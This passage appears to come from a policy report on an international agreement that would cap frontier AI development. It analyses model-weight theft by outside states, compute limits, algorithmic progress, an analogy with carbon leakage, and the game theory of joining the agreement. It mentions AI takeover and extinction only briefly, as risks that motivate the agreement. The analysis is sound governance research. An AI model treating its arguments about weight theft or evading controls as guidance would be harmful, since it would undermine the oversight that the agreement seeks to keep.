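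Anthropic also has far more computing power than most outsiders would have. Epoch AI estimates that it spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. The middle power's 10,000 H100s would have cost about $300 million in total at 2025 prices.

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and AI companies spend most of their computing power on experiments. If the small state used half its chips to run 5,000 AI researchers and the other half for experiments, each researcher would have a tenth of a chip for experiments. The middle power would have the same ratio, but could run experiments ten times as large. The AI researchers would presumably spend much of their time waiting for results or doing work that needs little computation, such as writing code.

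Barnett is more worried, arguing that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress just by running, without large training runs. It would also weaken a ban on research, because inspectors, who can interview human researchers, would have to find and monitor the chips running the model. The disagreement depends on how much a researcher can learn from small experiments, which the public evidence does not settle.

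### Training a successor

To overtake the members, the outsider has to build a better model than the one it stole. The cheapest way is to continue training the stolen weights. Eventually the outsider will probably want a larger model or a different architecture, and then it has to train a new model from scratch, using the stolen one as a source of data and advice.

The middle power's 116 days for a new 10^26 FLOP run do not include the experiments needed to decide what to train. MiniMax and another Chinese company, Zhipu AI, use much more computing power on experiments than on final runs, even though they can follow what American companies do. If experiments took three times as much computing power as the final run, the whole project would occupy the middle power's chips for about 15 months. The original developer's code and records would shorten the project, so a thief has good reason to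 take them along with the weights.

Training a frontier model also takes people who have done it before, or something close to it. Laboratories catch up quickly when someone else has shown that a result is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But an outsider that had caught up with members frozen at the agreement's limits would have no one ahead to follow. Epoch AI says that only a developer's own innovations can take it past the frontier, and that many of the most notable innovations have come from the organizations with the most computing power.

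### Level and rate of progress

Stealing a model immediately raises the capability of a state outside the agreement, but how fast that state progresses afterwards depends on its own chips, people and ideas. If the members are holding at the limit, the most it can steal is their best model. It then has a model as good as theirs, but members with more chips can still run many more copies, and it can get ahead only through further work.

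How much an outside state gains from a stolen model depends on how advanced its own AI already is. A small state with no AI industry would gain years of other people's work, while China would gain much less. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. McGuire put the gap at six to eight months in July 2026. American and British government testers judged Kimi K3 to be about six months behind in cyber capabilities, although its developer, Moonshot, had described it as comparable to the best American models.

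Other measures make the gap look smaller. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, puts the difference in performance at around 3 percent, which is hard to convert into months. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calls the American lead "narrow and fragile" in the Associated Press report *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026). The estimates in months are more useful here because they suggest how much time a theft would save China, which is about half a year for a model that its developer had already released and more for an unreleased one.

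A state can already get most of this by lawfully downloading an open-weight model. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, a gap on its capabilities index similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that a Mozilla study from September found the same lag for Chinese open models. A state that steals the best released model instead of downloading the best open one therefore currently gains about four months.

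AI-assisted research helps a country catch up faster even if it steals nothing. At its past pace, a country seven months behind a leader that had stopped advancing would catch up in seven months. If its research sped up as much as METR thinks Anthropic's has, it would need three and a half months, or anywhere from a little over two to about five and a half across METR's range.

These figures assume that the follower keeps its pace after the leader stops, which it may not. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide China's capabilities into those it produces at home and those it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other means. They want to know what the gap would be if the United States slowed down, which today's lag does not measure. If much of China's progress depends on American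 models, China could stay close behind for as long as the race lasts but might struggle to pull ahead once the United States stops.

### Chips and algorithmic progress

Limited access to chips hardly constrains a state that only wants to run or adapt a stolen model. McGuire thinks the best response to distillation is to cut Chinese companies off from American computing power, and Epoch AI considers compute the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. Their case is strong for training new models, but even there the limit weakens as algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed.

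The 2025 draft assumed that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, but newer estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) found 16-fold to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025, and its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) projects about 20-fold for the following year. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds 1.6-fold when the data and model size stay the same.

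The choice matters a lot for an outsider that cannot buy more chips. The table shows how long it would have to wait before it could train the equivalent of today's 10^26 FLOP model from scratch. The small state's training run lasts 116 days and the hidden cluster's lasts a year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait with 1,000 H100s | Wait with 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (Gundlach) | 4.9 years | 11.3 years |
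| 3-fold (2025 draft) | 2.1 years | 4.8 years |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 1 year | 2.3 years |
| 20-fold (MIRI) | 9 months | 1.8 years |

A state that stole a frontier model would be much further from building a better one than a state that could have built the original itself.

The faster rates probably overstate how quickly an outsider could move beyond the stolen model. MIRI's estimate is for catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to match a capability level that some model has already reached. Latecomers can train on the outputs of stronger models and on better data. Epoch AI suspects that better data, including synthetic data, explains much of the measured progress. A stolen model is an excellent source of such data, but it loses most of its value for training a new model once the new model matches its capabilities.

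*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which Gundlach co-wrote, finds that many gains credited to new algorithms may come from growing compute, because some innovations help more in larger training runs. In the paper's experiments, a modern transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. If most progress depends on scale in this way, a state with a fixed stock of chips will improve much more slowly than historical rates suggest. The evidence is thin, however, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the paper extrapolated to 10^23.

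Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale-dependent innovations help little in small training runs, but expects this to slow AI systems' work on improving AI only slightly, because of how he thinks companies measure their progress. His argument concerns leading AI companies, and it gives less reason to expect a small slowdown in a state whose largest run is a tenth or a hundredth the size of theirs.

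A lack of chips is likely to keep the small state from building a competitive successor for one to five years, or less if its AI researchers turn out to need few experiments. The middle power can already attempt one. China makes its own chips, but not enough of them. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* identifies chip manufacturing and immature software as the main bottlenecks, but notes that Chinese developers can train on domestic chips at extra cost.

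Members could respond to better algorithms by lowering the compute ceiling and monitoring smaller clusters, but only up to a point. Barnett warns that if a single consumer graphics card could ever train a catastrophically dangerous model, control through chips would probably become infeasible.

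## How a limit on members can shift AI development to outsiders

An agreement could also help outsiders that do not steal models. If members stop developing AI beyond a certain level, some researchers, money and customers may move to countries where that work can continue. Economists use the term "leakage" for the part of a restricted activity that moves to, or grows in, places the restriction does not cover. They have studied it most closely in climate policy, where governments worry that a carbon price at home will raise emissions abroad.

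### Carbon leakage

The leakage rate is the rise in outsiders' emissions divided by the cut in members' emissions, both compared with what would have happened without the policy. Suppose a group of countries puts a price on carbon and cuts its emissions by 100 million tons a year. Some steelmaking moves to countries without a carbon price, and emissions there rise by 14 million tons a year. The leakage rate is 14 percent, and global emissions fall by 86 million tons a year. If the foreign steelworks were much dirtier, the rate could in theory pass 100 percent, and the policy would increase global emissions.

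The most familiar cause is lost competitiveness. A steelmaker that pays for its emissions has to charge more, so some customers buy from competitors that don't pay. Companies may also build their next plant abroad, which takes years to show up in the figures but then lasts for decades. Even if no factory moves, members burning less coal and oil lowers world prices, which leads outsiders to burn more. *Climate Policy and the Carbon Haven Effect* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) uses the term "carbon havens" for countries with laxer policies that could attract such production.

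Most estimates of leakage come from economic models. *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013) collected 310 such estimates from 25 studies. Some of the scenarios included a border charge, a tax on imports based on the carbon emitted in making them.

| Leakage rate in the models | Average | Typical range | Full range |
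|---|---|---|---|
| Without a border charge | 14% | 5% to 25% | 2% to 41% |
| With a border charge | 6% | −5% to 15% | −41% to 27% |

A negative leakage rate means outsiders' emissions also fell. After accounting for other differences between the scenarios, Branger and Quirion estimate that border charges reduce leakage by 6 percentage points. The published version of their analysis, *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage* (2014), confirms that leakage is lower when the coalition is larger.

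The results depend heavily on the type of model. Models of whole economies mostly estimate that heavy industry would lose up to 3 percent of its output without border charges, while models of single industries estimate a loss of 8 to 15 percent. By 2013, studies of actual carbon prices had found no evidence of leakage, possibly because governments had shielded the industries most likely to leave. The OECD (2020) pointed out that most measures against leakage at that time were partial exemptions from carbon prices. The lack of observed leakage is therefore weak evidence about what a strict limit without exemptions would do.

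### The EU's border charge

According to *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026), the European Union created the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, a border charge, to replace the free emission permits that had protected its industry. The charge has been fully in force since January 2026 and applies to steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen.

Importers must buy one certificate for each ton of carbon dioxide emitted in making their goods. The European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates* explains that the price follows the EU's own carbon market, so that foreign and domestic producers face the same cost. The price rose from €75.36 in the first quarter of 2026 to €82.32 in the third (Crane 2026, *SKDM'de üçüncü çeyrek fiyatı 82,32 euro*). At the third-quarter price, if making a ton of steel emits two tons of carbon dioxide, the importer owes about €165 before deductions.

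One of those deductions is for any carbon price the producer has already paid at home. *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026) reports that the Commission set detailed rules for this deduction in November and explicitly included Turkey's emissions trading system. The deduction gives foreign governments a reason to adopt their own carbon price, because they then collect money that would otherwise go to Europe.

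According to Silva (2026), *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*, certificate sales don't begin until February 1, 2027, and importers have until September 30 of that year to surrender certificates for their 2026 imports. Nobody has bought one yet, and it will take years to find out how much leakage the charge prevents.

The EU is already working to close gaps in its carbon border levy. Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) describes a provisional deal of December 1 that would, from 2028, extend the levy to 417 more products made largely of steel or aluminium. At present a foreign company can avoid the charge by turning steel into a simple product before shipping it. The deal, which the Council and Parliament still have to adopt, also targets resource shuffling, in which exporters send their cleanest goods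 to Europe and sell the dirtier ones elsewhere. Silva's *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension* (2026) reports objections from carmakers and other manufacturers that reliable emissions data do not exist for many complex products. Importers without data would have to use default values, which may overstate the true emissions.

### Nordhaus's climate club

A border charge on carbon, like the EU's, mainly protects members' industries. It does little to persuade other countries to join, because most emissions come from goods and services that never cross a border. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 percent of its electricity, so such a charge would barely affect its coal-fired power plants.

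*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) proposes a blunter tool for getting countries to join. Members of a climate club agree on a minimum carbon price and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from countries outside the club, regardless of carbon content. The tariff is meant to overcome free-riding. A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost but gets only a small share of the benefit, so it does best by leaving the cuts to others. In Nordhaus's simplest model, a country acting alone sets a carbon price equal to the global damage from a ton of carbon dioxide multiplied by its own share of the world economy, so each of ten equal countries would charge a tenth of the right price.

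In one of his examples, the other rich countries have formed a club with a carbon price of $25 per ton, and the United States is deciding whether to join. Joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out if the club had no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off if the club charged outsiders a 4 percent tariff. As a member, it would avoid the tariff on its exports and could charge it on imports from the remaining outsiders.

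Nordhaus then simulated 15 regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. A few of the results show the pattern:

| Carbon price per ton | Tariff on outsiders | Regions that join, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | None | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | About 2% or more | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with membership changing |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with membership changing |

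At a carbon price of $100 per ton, even a 10 percent tariff did not get every region to join. The cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price, while the harm from a given tariff stays the same, so above some price most countries prefer to pay the tariff. When few members remain, the tariff also applies to less of an outsider's trade.

The model leaves out retaliation. Nordhaus wants trade law changed to allow the tariffs and forbid outsiders from retaliating, but a large economy might retaliate anyway. He also warns that linking climate policy to trade could damage an open trading system that took decades to negotiate. He presents the club as an illustration of how incentives work rather than as a proposed treaty.

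The $100 case is probably the most relevant to AI. A low carbon price requires a country to change its economy slightly, whereas a strict capability limit requires it to give up all further progress at the frontier. The comparison is loose, since a government that believed superintelligence would kill its people would also gain far more from an effective limit than any country gains from a carbon price. A government that did not believe this would see mostly what it would give up, and a tariff of a few percent might not change its mind.

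### How AI development could move

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the 2025 draft agreement, has described several ways outsiders could weaken it. Most have a counterpart in carbon leakage.

| Channel | Carbon | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Buyers switch to cheaper foreign steel | Users switch to outsiders' AI services |
| Investment | Companies build plants abroad | Investors fund laboratories and data centers abroad |
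| Inputs | Fuel becomes cheaper for outsiders | Researchers become easier for outsiders to hire |
| Copying | No close counterpart | Outsiders copy or distill members' models |

**Researchers.** If members' laboratories stop frontier work, hundreds of specialists will lose the jobs they trained for, and outsiders will be able to hire them for less. As in the fuel channel, members' restraint makes an input cheaper for everyone else, but each researcher matters far more than a barrel of oil. The MIRI team notes that few people can advance frontier AI, so an outsider could gain a great deal from hiring even a handful.

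The draft would forbid people from member states to carry out or assist banned research anywhere in the world. Violators would risk arrest, though this might not deter someone who never planned to return. Members would also pay for former AI developers to move into safer research. This may work better than the threat of arrest, because outsiders would have to pay more to recruit researchers, and those who want to stay would have a reason to.

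Investors who can no longer fund larger models in member states may look for laboratories elsewhere. But an outsider that cannot import AI chips has little to spend a large investment on except people and research. It might instead rent chips in member states over the internet, so the draft agreement requires members to monitor how their large clusters are used. A member's own company could also secretly move banned research abroad.

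Research on algorithms and chip design is easier to relocate than training because it needs less hardware. The MIRI team thinks a state with few chips would need many years of such research to offset the members' advantage in computing power.

Companies outside the agreement could draw customers away from companies in member states. They would not have to pay for monitoring or safety work, so they could charge less, and once their models passed the limit, they could also offer a better product. Their revenue would pay for more chips and researchers, while companies in member states would press their governments to leave the agreement. Under the draft, members would therefore ban imports of outsiders' AI services.

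How many customers could switch also depends on chips. Under the earlier assumptions, a small state with 1,000 H100-equivalents could run about 10,000 copies of a large model, far too few to take much of a market that serves more than a billion people. A rival great power with a million chips could take a substantial share. For the small state, hiring researchers and copying models would matter much more than gaining customers.

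**Copied models.** Theft, distillation and downloads would let an outsider gain from work that members had already paid for.

The same dependence on members could also produce negative leakage. After a freeze, outsiders would have fewer new models and papers to learn from, so they might advance more slowly than without the agreement. For a country that has relied heavily on distillation, the slowdown could outweigh what it gained from new researchers and investors. The MIRI team gives no figures for any of these effects, and it is uncertain whether their combined effect would speed up or slow down outsiders' progress.

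### Measuring capability leakage

Capability leakage could be measured like carbon leakage, as the extra capability that the best outsider gained because of the agreement divided by the capability that members gave up. Both would be measured on the same index of test results over the same period.

However, this would miss cases where an outsider passes the limit through its own efforts, without any help from the agreement. A second measure, which might be called overshoot, would divide how far the best outsider's model is past the limit by how far the world's best model would have passed it without an agreement.

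Suppose members' best model scores 150 when they agree to stop, and the best outsider's scores 140. Without an agreement, the members would reach 180 in three years and the outsider 170. With the agreement, the outsider has fewer new results to learn from and reaches only 165. If it steals the members' best model on the first day, it starts 10 points higher and reaches 175.

| After three years (illustrative) | Members | Best outsider | Capability leakage | Overshoot |
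|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 180 | 170 | – | – |
| Agreement, no theft | 150 | 165 | −17% | 50% |
| Agreement and theft | 150 | 175 | 17% | 83% |

Without theft, capability leakage is negative because the agreement has slowed the outsider down, but the outsider has still made half of the advance that members gave up. A government worried about jobs or commercial competition might be satisfied with that result, while one worried about extinction would conclude from the overshoot that the agreement was failing.

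The hardest number to estimate is how far each side's AI would have advanced without the agreement. Members could ask several independent groups to forecast this before the agreement took effect, so that nobody could later adjust the forecast to fit the outcome. They would then need regular test results for outsiders' models. Public models are easy to test, but only intelligence agencies might know about a military model, so the true overshoot could be larger than the measured one.

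Data on researchers, investment and use could give earlier warning of a shift to outsiders. Papers and professional profiles show where many researchers work, and company filings show some of the investment. Cloud companies and app stores could report how much use goes to outsiders' services. Analysts could separate the agreement's effect from other trends by comparing AI researchers with a similar group, such as database engineers. If both groups moved abroad at the same rate, the agreement would probably not be the cause.

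Any such index would also need careful interpretation, because ten points near the limit might add little danger while the next ten might enable a model to build its own successor.

### Where the comparison with carbon fails

A ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so a climate agreement with 14 percent leakage still delivers 86 percent of the intended cut. Job losses add up in roughly the same way, but a single developer may be enough to create a dangerous capability. In that case, an average leakage rate is of little use, and members need to know what the most advanced outsider can do.

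A stolen AI model can spread among outsiders faster than steelmaking can move abroad, because the model can be copied. When steelmaking moves, producers must build furnaces and burn coal for every ton of steel, so the shift is gradual, and members can partly reverse it by changing their policy. A stolen model can reach ten countries in a day, and each can pass it on without losing its own copy. One theft from one member could therefore raise the starting point of every outsider at once.

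Capability also has no price comparable to the carbon price. The EU can charge €82.32 per ton because it can estimate tons and has a market that prices them. Even so, the 417 additional products and the dispute over default values show how hard carbon is to trace through a supply chain. AI would be harder to trace, because a foreign model's work might reach a member state as computer code or an engineering design, with nothing to show which model produced it. The most dangerous systems might never be exported in any form, much like the electricity from American coal plants.

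Nordhaus's uniform tariff avoids the measurement problem because members only need to know whether a country has joined. They could charge it on an AI outsider's steel, clothing or oil. But a tariff also lets a state pay and continue development. That is acceptable in the climate model, because with a $50 carbon price and a 6 percent tariff, the club still produces gains of $228 billion a year even though two regions stay out. Nordhaus did not model a catastrophic threshold beyond which damages are unlimited, and notes that one would raise different design problems. If superintelligence is such a threshold, one of those two regions could be enough to cross it, and its tariff payments would not compensate anyone for the damage.

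## Whether fear of theft keeps states from joining

A government whose companies build the world's best AI has the most to lose from an agreement that fails. If it joins and its laboratories stop at the limit, a less careful state outside the agreement could overtake them by stealing and improving their best model. The government's own companies' work would then have helped a rival, and the dangerous research would continue with fewer precautions. If the government had stayed out, its laboratories could at least have responded with a better model. A government that foresees this may refuse to join, and the limit would achieve little without the leading AI powers.

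The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts much of this objection to its own proposal. It writes that if only some states join, the most cautious ones slow down while the reckless ones race ahead, which raises the odds of an AI takeover, extinction or war. It also describes monitoring as a deterrent to joining, because members have to watch every state outside the agreement, even harmless ones. This burden is heaviest at the start, when there are many outsiders and few members to share the work, and it would be hardest on small countries with little intelligence capacity.

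### A model of the decision to join

The strength of the objection depends on how likely theft is and how much more it hurts a member than a state that stayed out. A simple model of one government's choice needs four quantities, the harms and gains all in the same arbitrary units:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | Net gain from joining if theft were impossible |
| p | Probability that an outsider steals the state's best model |
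| D_in | Harm from the theft if the state has joined |
| D_out | Harm from the theft if the state has stayed out |

Let staying out with no theft be worth zero. On average, joining is then worth G − p × D_in, and staying out is worth −p × D_out. Joining is better when G is greater than p × (D_in − D_out). If G is positive and theft hurts members more than others, this means that joining pays when

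p < G / (D_in − D_out)

With G = 10, D_in = 40 and D_out = 15, the threshold is 10/25, or 0.40. If members could reduce D_in to 30, the threshold would rise to 10/15, or 0.67.

| Probability of theft | Staying out | Joining, D_in = 40 | Joining, D_in = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.5 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.3 | −4.5 | −2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −7.5 | −10 | −5 |
| 0.7 | −10.5 | −18 | −11 |

If the probability of theft is 0.3, the government should still join the agreement, even though the expected harm from theft (12) exceeds the gain from joining (10). It would lose 2 by joining but 4.5 by refusing, because spies also steal from states that stay out. Ignoring the harm to non-members would lower the probability above which the government should refuse from 0.40 to 0.25.

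An earlier illustration assumed a 10 percent chance of theft each year, which adds up to 41 percent over five years and 65 percent over ten. If D_in is 40, the five-year risk is just enough to make joining a mistake, but if D_in is 30, joining is still slightly better than staying out even at the ten-year risk. All these numbers are invented, but they show that limiting the damage from a theft can matter as much as preventing it.

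### When theft is a reason to join

A theft tends to hurt members more than non-members because members cannot respond by building a better model. But the limit also makes the models that can be stolen from members less capable. In the earlier example of capability leakage, the members' best model stayed at a score of 150 under the agreement and would have reached 180 in three years without it. A spy who broke in during the third year would get a far more powerful model from a state that had never joined.

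If this effect were strong enough, D_in could fall below D_out. With D_in at 12 and D_out at 15, joining is worth 10 + 3p more than staying out. The government should then join whatever the risk of theft, and a higher risk strengthens the case for joining.

Whether D_in is larger than D_out depends partly on what the government fears, so two governments that agree on every fact about espionage could still make opposite decisions about joining. If a government fears losing its lead, theft is worse for a member, because a state that is still racing will soon have a better model than the one it lost. If it fears that somebody will build AI that nobody can control, the harm depends mostly on how powerful the stolen model is. Theft is then worse for a non-member, because an unlimited race produces more dangerous models to steal.

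Most governments have no frontier model to lose. If spies copy an American model, a country such as Portugal or Kenya suffers about the same harm whether or not it has joined the agreement. If D_in were 16 and D_out were 15, the threshold would be 10, which is higher than any probability can be. Fear for their own models can therefore deter only the United States, China and perhaps a few other countries, but an agreement needs those countries most.

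### How the proposed responses change the terms

Each of the main responses to theft works on a different part of the formula:

| Response | Effect in the model |
|---|---|
| Better security for model weights | Lowers p |
| Export controls agreed among suppliers | Lower D_in, because the thief has fewer chips |
| Trade bans on outsiders | Raise G, because staying out costs more |
| Benefits for members | Raise G |
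| Sanctions for acquiring or using stolen models | Lower p if they deter thieves, and D_in if they hinder use |
| Clauses that let members respond to outsiders' advances | Lower D_in |

Export controls would also reduce the harm to a state that stayed out, but they would still make joining more attractive. If they halved both harms, to 20 and 7.5, the threshold would double to 0.80. A clause that makes it easy to resume development also reduces the harm from theft, but it may reduce G as well, because members will trust each other's restraint less.

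The model assumes that joining does not change the probability of theft, but joining could raise or lower it. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information through verification among the drawbacks of their agreement, whereas moving chips into a few well-guarded sites could make theft harder. Suppose a state's chance of theft is 0.3 outside the agreement and 0.5 inside it. With the original harms, joining is worth −10 and staying out −4.5, so a state that should have joined at equal risk should now refuse.

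The model also uses averages, while a government may care more about the worst case. It allows for only one theft and leaves out the harm that one state's poor security does to other members. Its most serious flaw is that it treats other governments' choices as fixed, when G depends on how many states join and each state is making the same calculation.

### Free riders and the need for assurance

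In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studied how such choices interact. He starts from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty between sovereign states. A treaty therefore lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, has published a worked example of Barrett's theory in which ten identical countries share a pollution problem. Removing a unit of pollution is worth 10 to every country, and a country that removes q units bears a cost of 0.125 × q². Members choose the cuts that are best for the members as a group, while each outsider cuts 40 units, the amount that is best for itself.

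| Members | Cut by each member | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 9 | 360 | 16,600 | 32,600 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – |

A third country loses nothing by joining, since it gets 4,600 either way. A fourth would get 5,600 as a member but 6,200 if it stayed outside the group of three, so membership stops at three. Those three secure about 12 percent of what all ten could gain by cooperating. Other assumptions about costs and benefits give different numbers, but in this kind of model many countries in a large group join a treaty only when cooperation would achieve little.

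Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that the most valuable treaties are often the hardest to sustain. When a treaty requires a great deal of its members, only a severe penalty will stop them from leaving. Severe penalties usually also hurt the countries that impose them, so governments may doubt that anyone would do so.

The pollution example is a free-rider problem, like the one Nordhaus's climate club is meant to overcome. An assurance problem is easier to solve. In an assurance problem, a country wants to do its part if the others do theirs, but fears being the only one.

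Whether a government should join could depend on what it believes it would gain by racing alone after the others had stopped. Suppose it gains 10 if every state stops, gains nothing if every state races, and loses 20 if it stops while the others race. If it thinks superintelligence would probably kill its own people, it might value racing alone at zero, and should then join if it is more than two-thirds sure that the others will stop. If it expects racing alone to bring a lasting military advantage worth 15, it should refuse even if it is certain that the others will stop.

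In the MIRI team's view of the danger, AI is an assurance problem, because no state gains from being the only one to build something that kills everyone. Theft makes assurance harder to give because it increases the number of states that have to hold back. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) also treats restraint as a matter of assurance, and argues that shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could give each side enough confidence without trust. But if leaders in either country see superintelligence mainly as a source of power, better assurance will not be enough, and members would have to change what those leaders stand to gain or lose by building it.

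Penalties on outsiders can give states a reason to join an agreement. Barrett points out that once enough countries belong to a treaty that restricts trade with outsiders, the rest may prefer to join, although members may still be tempted to do less than they promised. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) concludes that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, but warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. Barrett recommends splitting the problem into separate but linked agreements. For AI, governments could begin with an agreement on protecting model weights, which would make theft less likely before anyone had to accept a capability limit.

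### Waiting until enough states have joined

Many treaties take effect only after a set number of states have ratified them. Such a minimum-participation rule lets a government commit without the risk of acting alone. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, required 55 ratifications, including enough from rich and former communist countries to cover at least 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. It met this condition only after Russia ratified in 2004.

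In theory, the rule can also discourage free riding. If the pollution treaty needed all ten signatures, each country would get 20,000 with the treaty and 3,800 without it, so all would sign. But if one country refused, the other nine would get 16,600 each by dropping the rule and going ahead, far more than 3,800, and the holdout would get 32,600. A country that expects the others to do this would therefore do better by refusing. Barrett raises the same problem with theories of cooperation that assume countries cannot renegotiate, since in practice they often do.

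If an agreement takes effect only once certain states have joined, and the others will not drop that rule, each required state has a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states to take effect. Several, including the United States and China, have not ratified it, and three decades later it is still not in force.

An AI agreement could require ratification by the United States, China and the main chipmaking countries before it took effect, so that neither great power had to stop first. Requiring ratification by every country able to run a stolen model would be impractical, because a few dozen chips are enough to run one. Waiting for ratification would also do more harm than it did for nuclear tests, because laboratories would keep improving their models in the meantime, leaving more capable ones on members' servers for spies to steal once the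 limit took effect.

### The Kyoto Protocol and the INF Treaty

On July 25, 1997, five months before governments concluded the Kyoto Protocol, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution, a result that the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Kyoto Anniversary* reports approvingly. According to Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 205*, the resolution said the United States should not sign a climate agreement that would seriously harm the US economy, or one that required new emission cuts of rich countries unless developing countries took on scheduled commitments in the same period. The preamble in the U.S. Congress text lists China, Mexico, India, Brazil and South Korea among the 129 developing countries.

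Jack Kemp, a former Republican vice-presidential candidate, noted in a newspaper article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1997) that the resolution was non-binding. It still had influence. The United States signed the protocol in November 1998, but the Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change* explains that President Clinton never sent it to the Senate, acknowledging that developing countries had not made the commitments the senators wanted. The Bush administration rejected the protocol in March 2001.

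The episode is good evidence that American politicians resist limits that spare their competitors. It is weaker evidence about states outside an agreement, because China and India took part in the climate negotiations but had no binding targets. The vote also doesn't show how much their exemption mattered, since a senator who cared only about the cost to the American economy would also have voted yes. Most other rich countries ratified the protocol, and it took effect without the United States.

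The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is an example of a state leaving an agreement after an outsider grew stronger. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. China was not a party and built a large force of such missiles. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, then head of US forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95 percent of China's land-based missile force would violate the treaty if China belonged to it. When President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave, he mentioned both Russia and China. The withdrawal took effect in August 2019.

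The US government's formal reason for leaving the INF Treaty was that Russia had broken it by developing a banned missile, which Washington had alleged since 2014. The treaty lasted three decades without China, but by 2018 China's absence gave Washington a reason not to try harder to save it. China needed many years to build its missiles, which gave the members time to adjust. A stolen AI model could turn a weak outsider into a strong one much faster.

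### Statements about AI in 2025 and 2026

American officials and executives often cite competition with China as a reason not to stop AI development. In September 2026 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that the United States would lose its competitive edge over China if it imposed a moratorium. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI laboratories should answer for what they create, but that staying ahead of China was important. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Reuters for both remarks.

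In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described building AI carefully as "in genuine tension" with the need for democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states, according to Futurism's *In Excelsis AI*. By September he was calling for companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating limits among democracies, and coordinating with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible." He argued that such pacing need not sacrifice the American lead.

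In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposes a full stop, calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. Only the first reason is about states outside an agreement, so even a guarantee that no rival would overtake the United States might not persuade him to support a pause. He also runs a company that would lose a great deal of revenue under a strict limit.

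Chinese officials see American proposals to slow AI development as a way to hold China back. Amodei's September essay proposed a slowdown and also asked Washington to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States wants technological hegemony. The foreign ministry called his warning about Chinese AI "fearmongering," according to the Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead.

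Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, experts thought he and Trump were unlikely to agree on an AI slowdown. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) describes both leaders as apparently uninterested in the idea and perhaps even hostile to it. Amodei later welcomed the White House's steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help with assurance, but it would not limit either country's AI.

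### Fear of theft and fear of rivals

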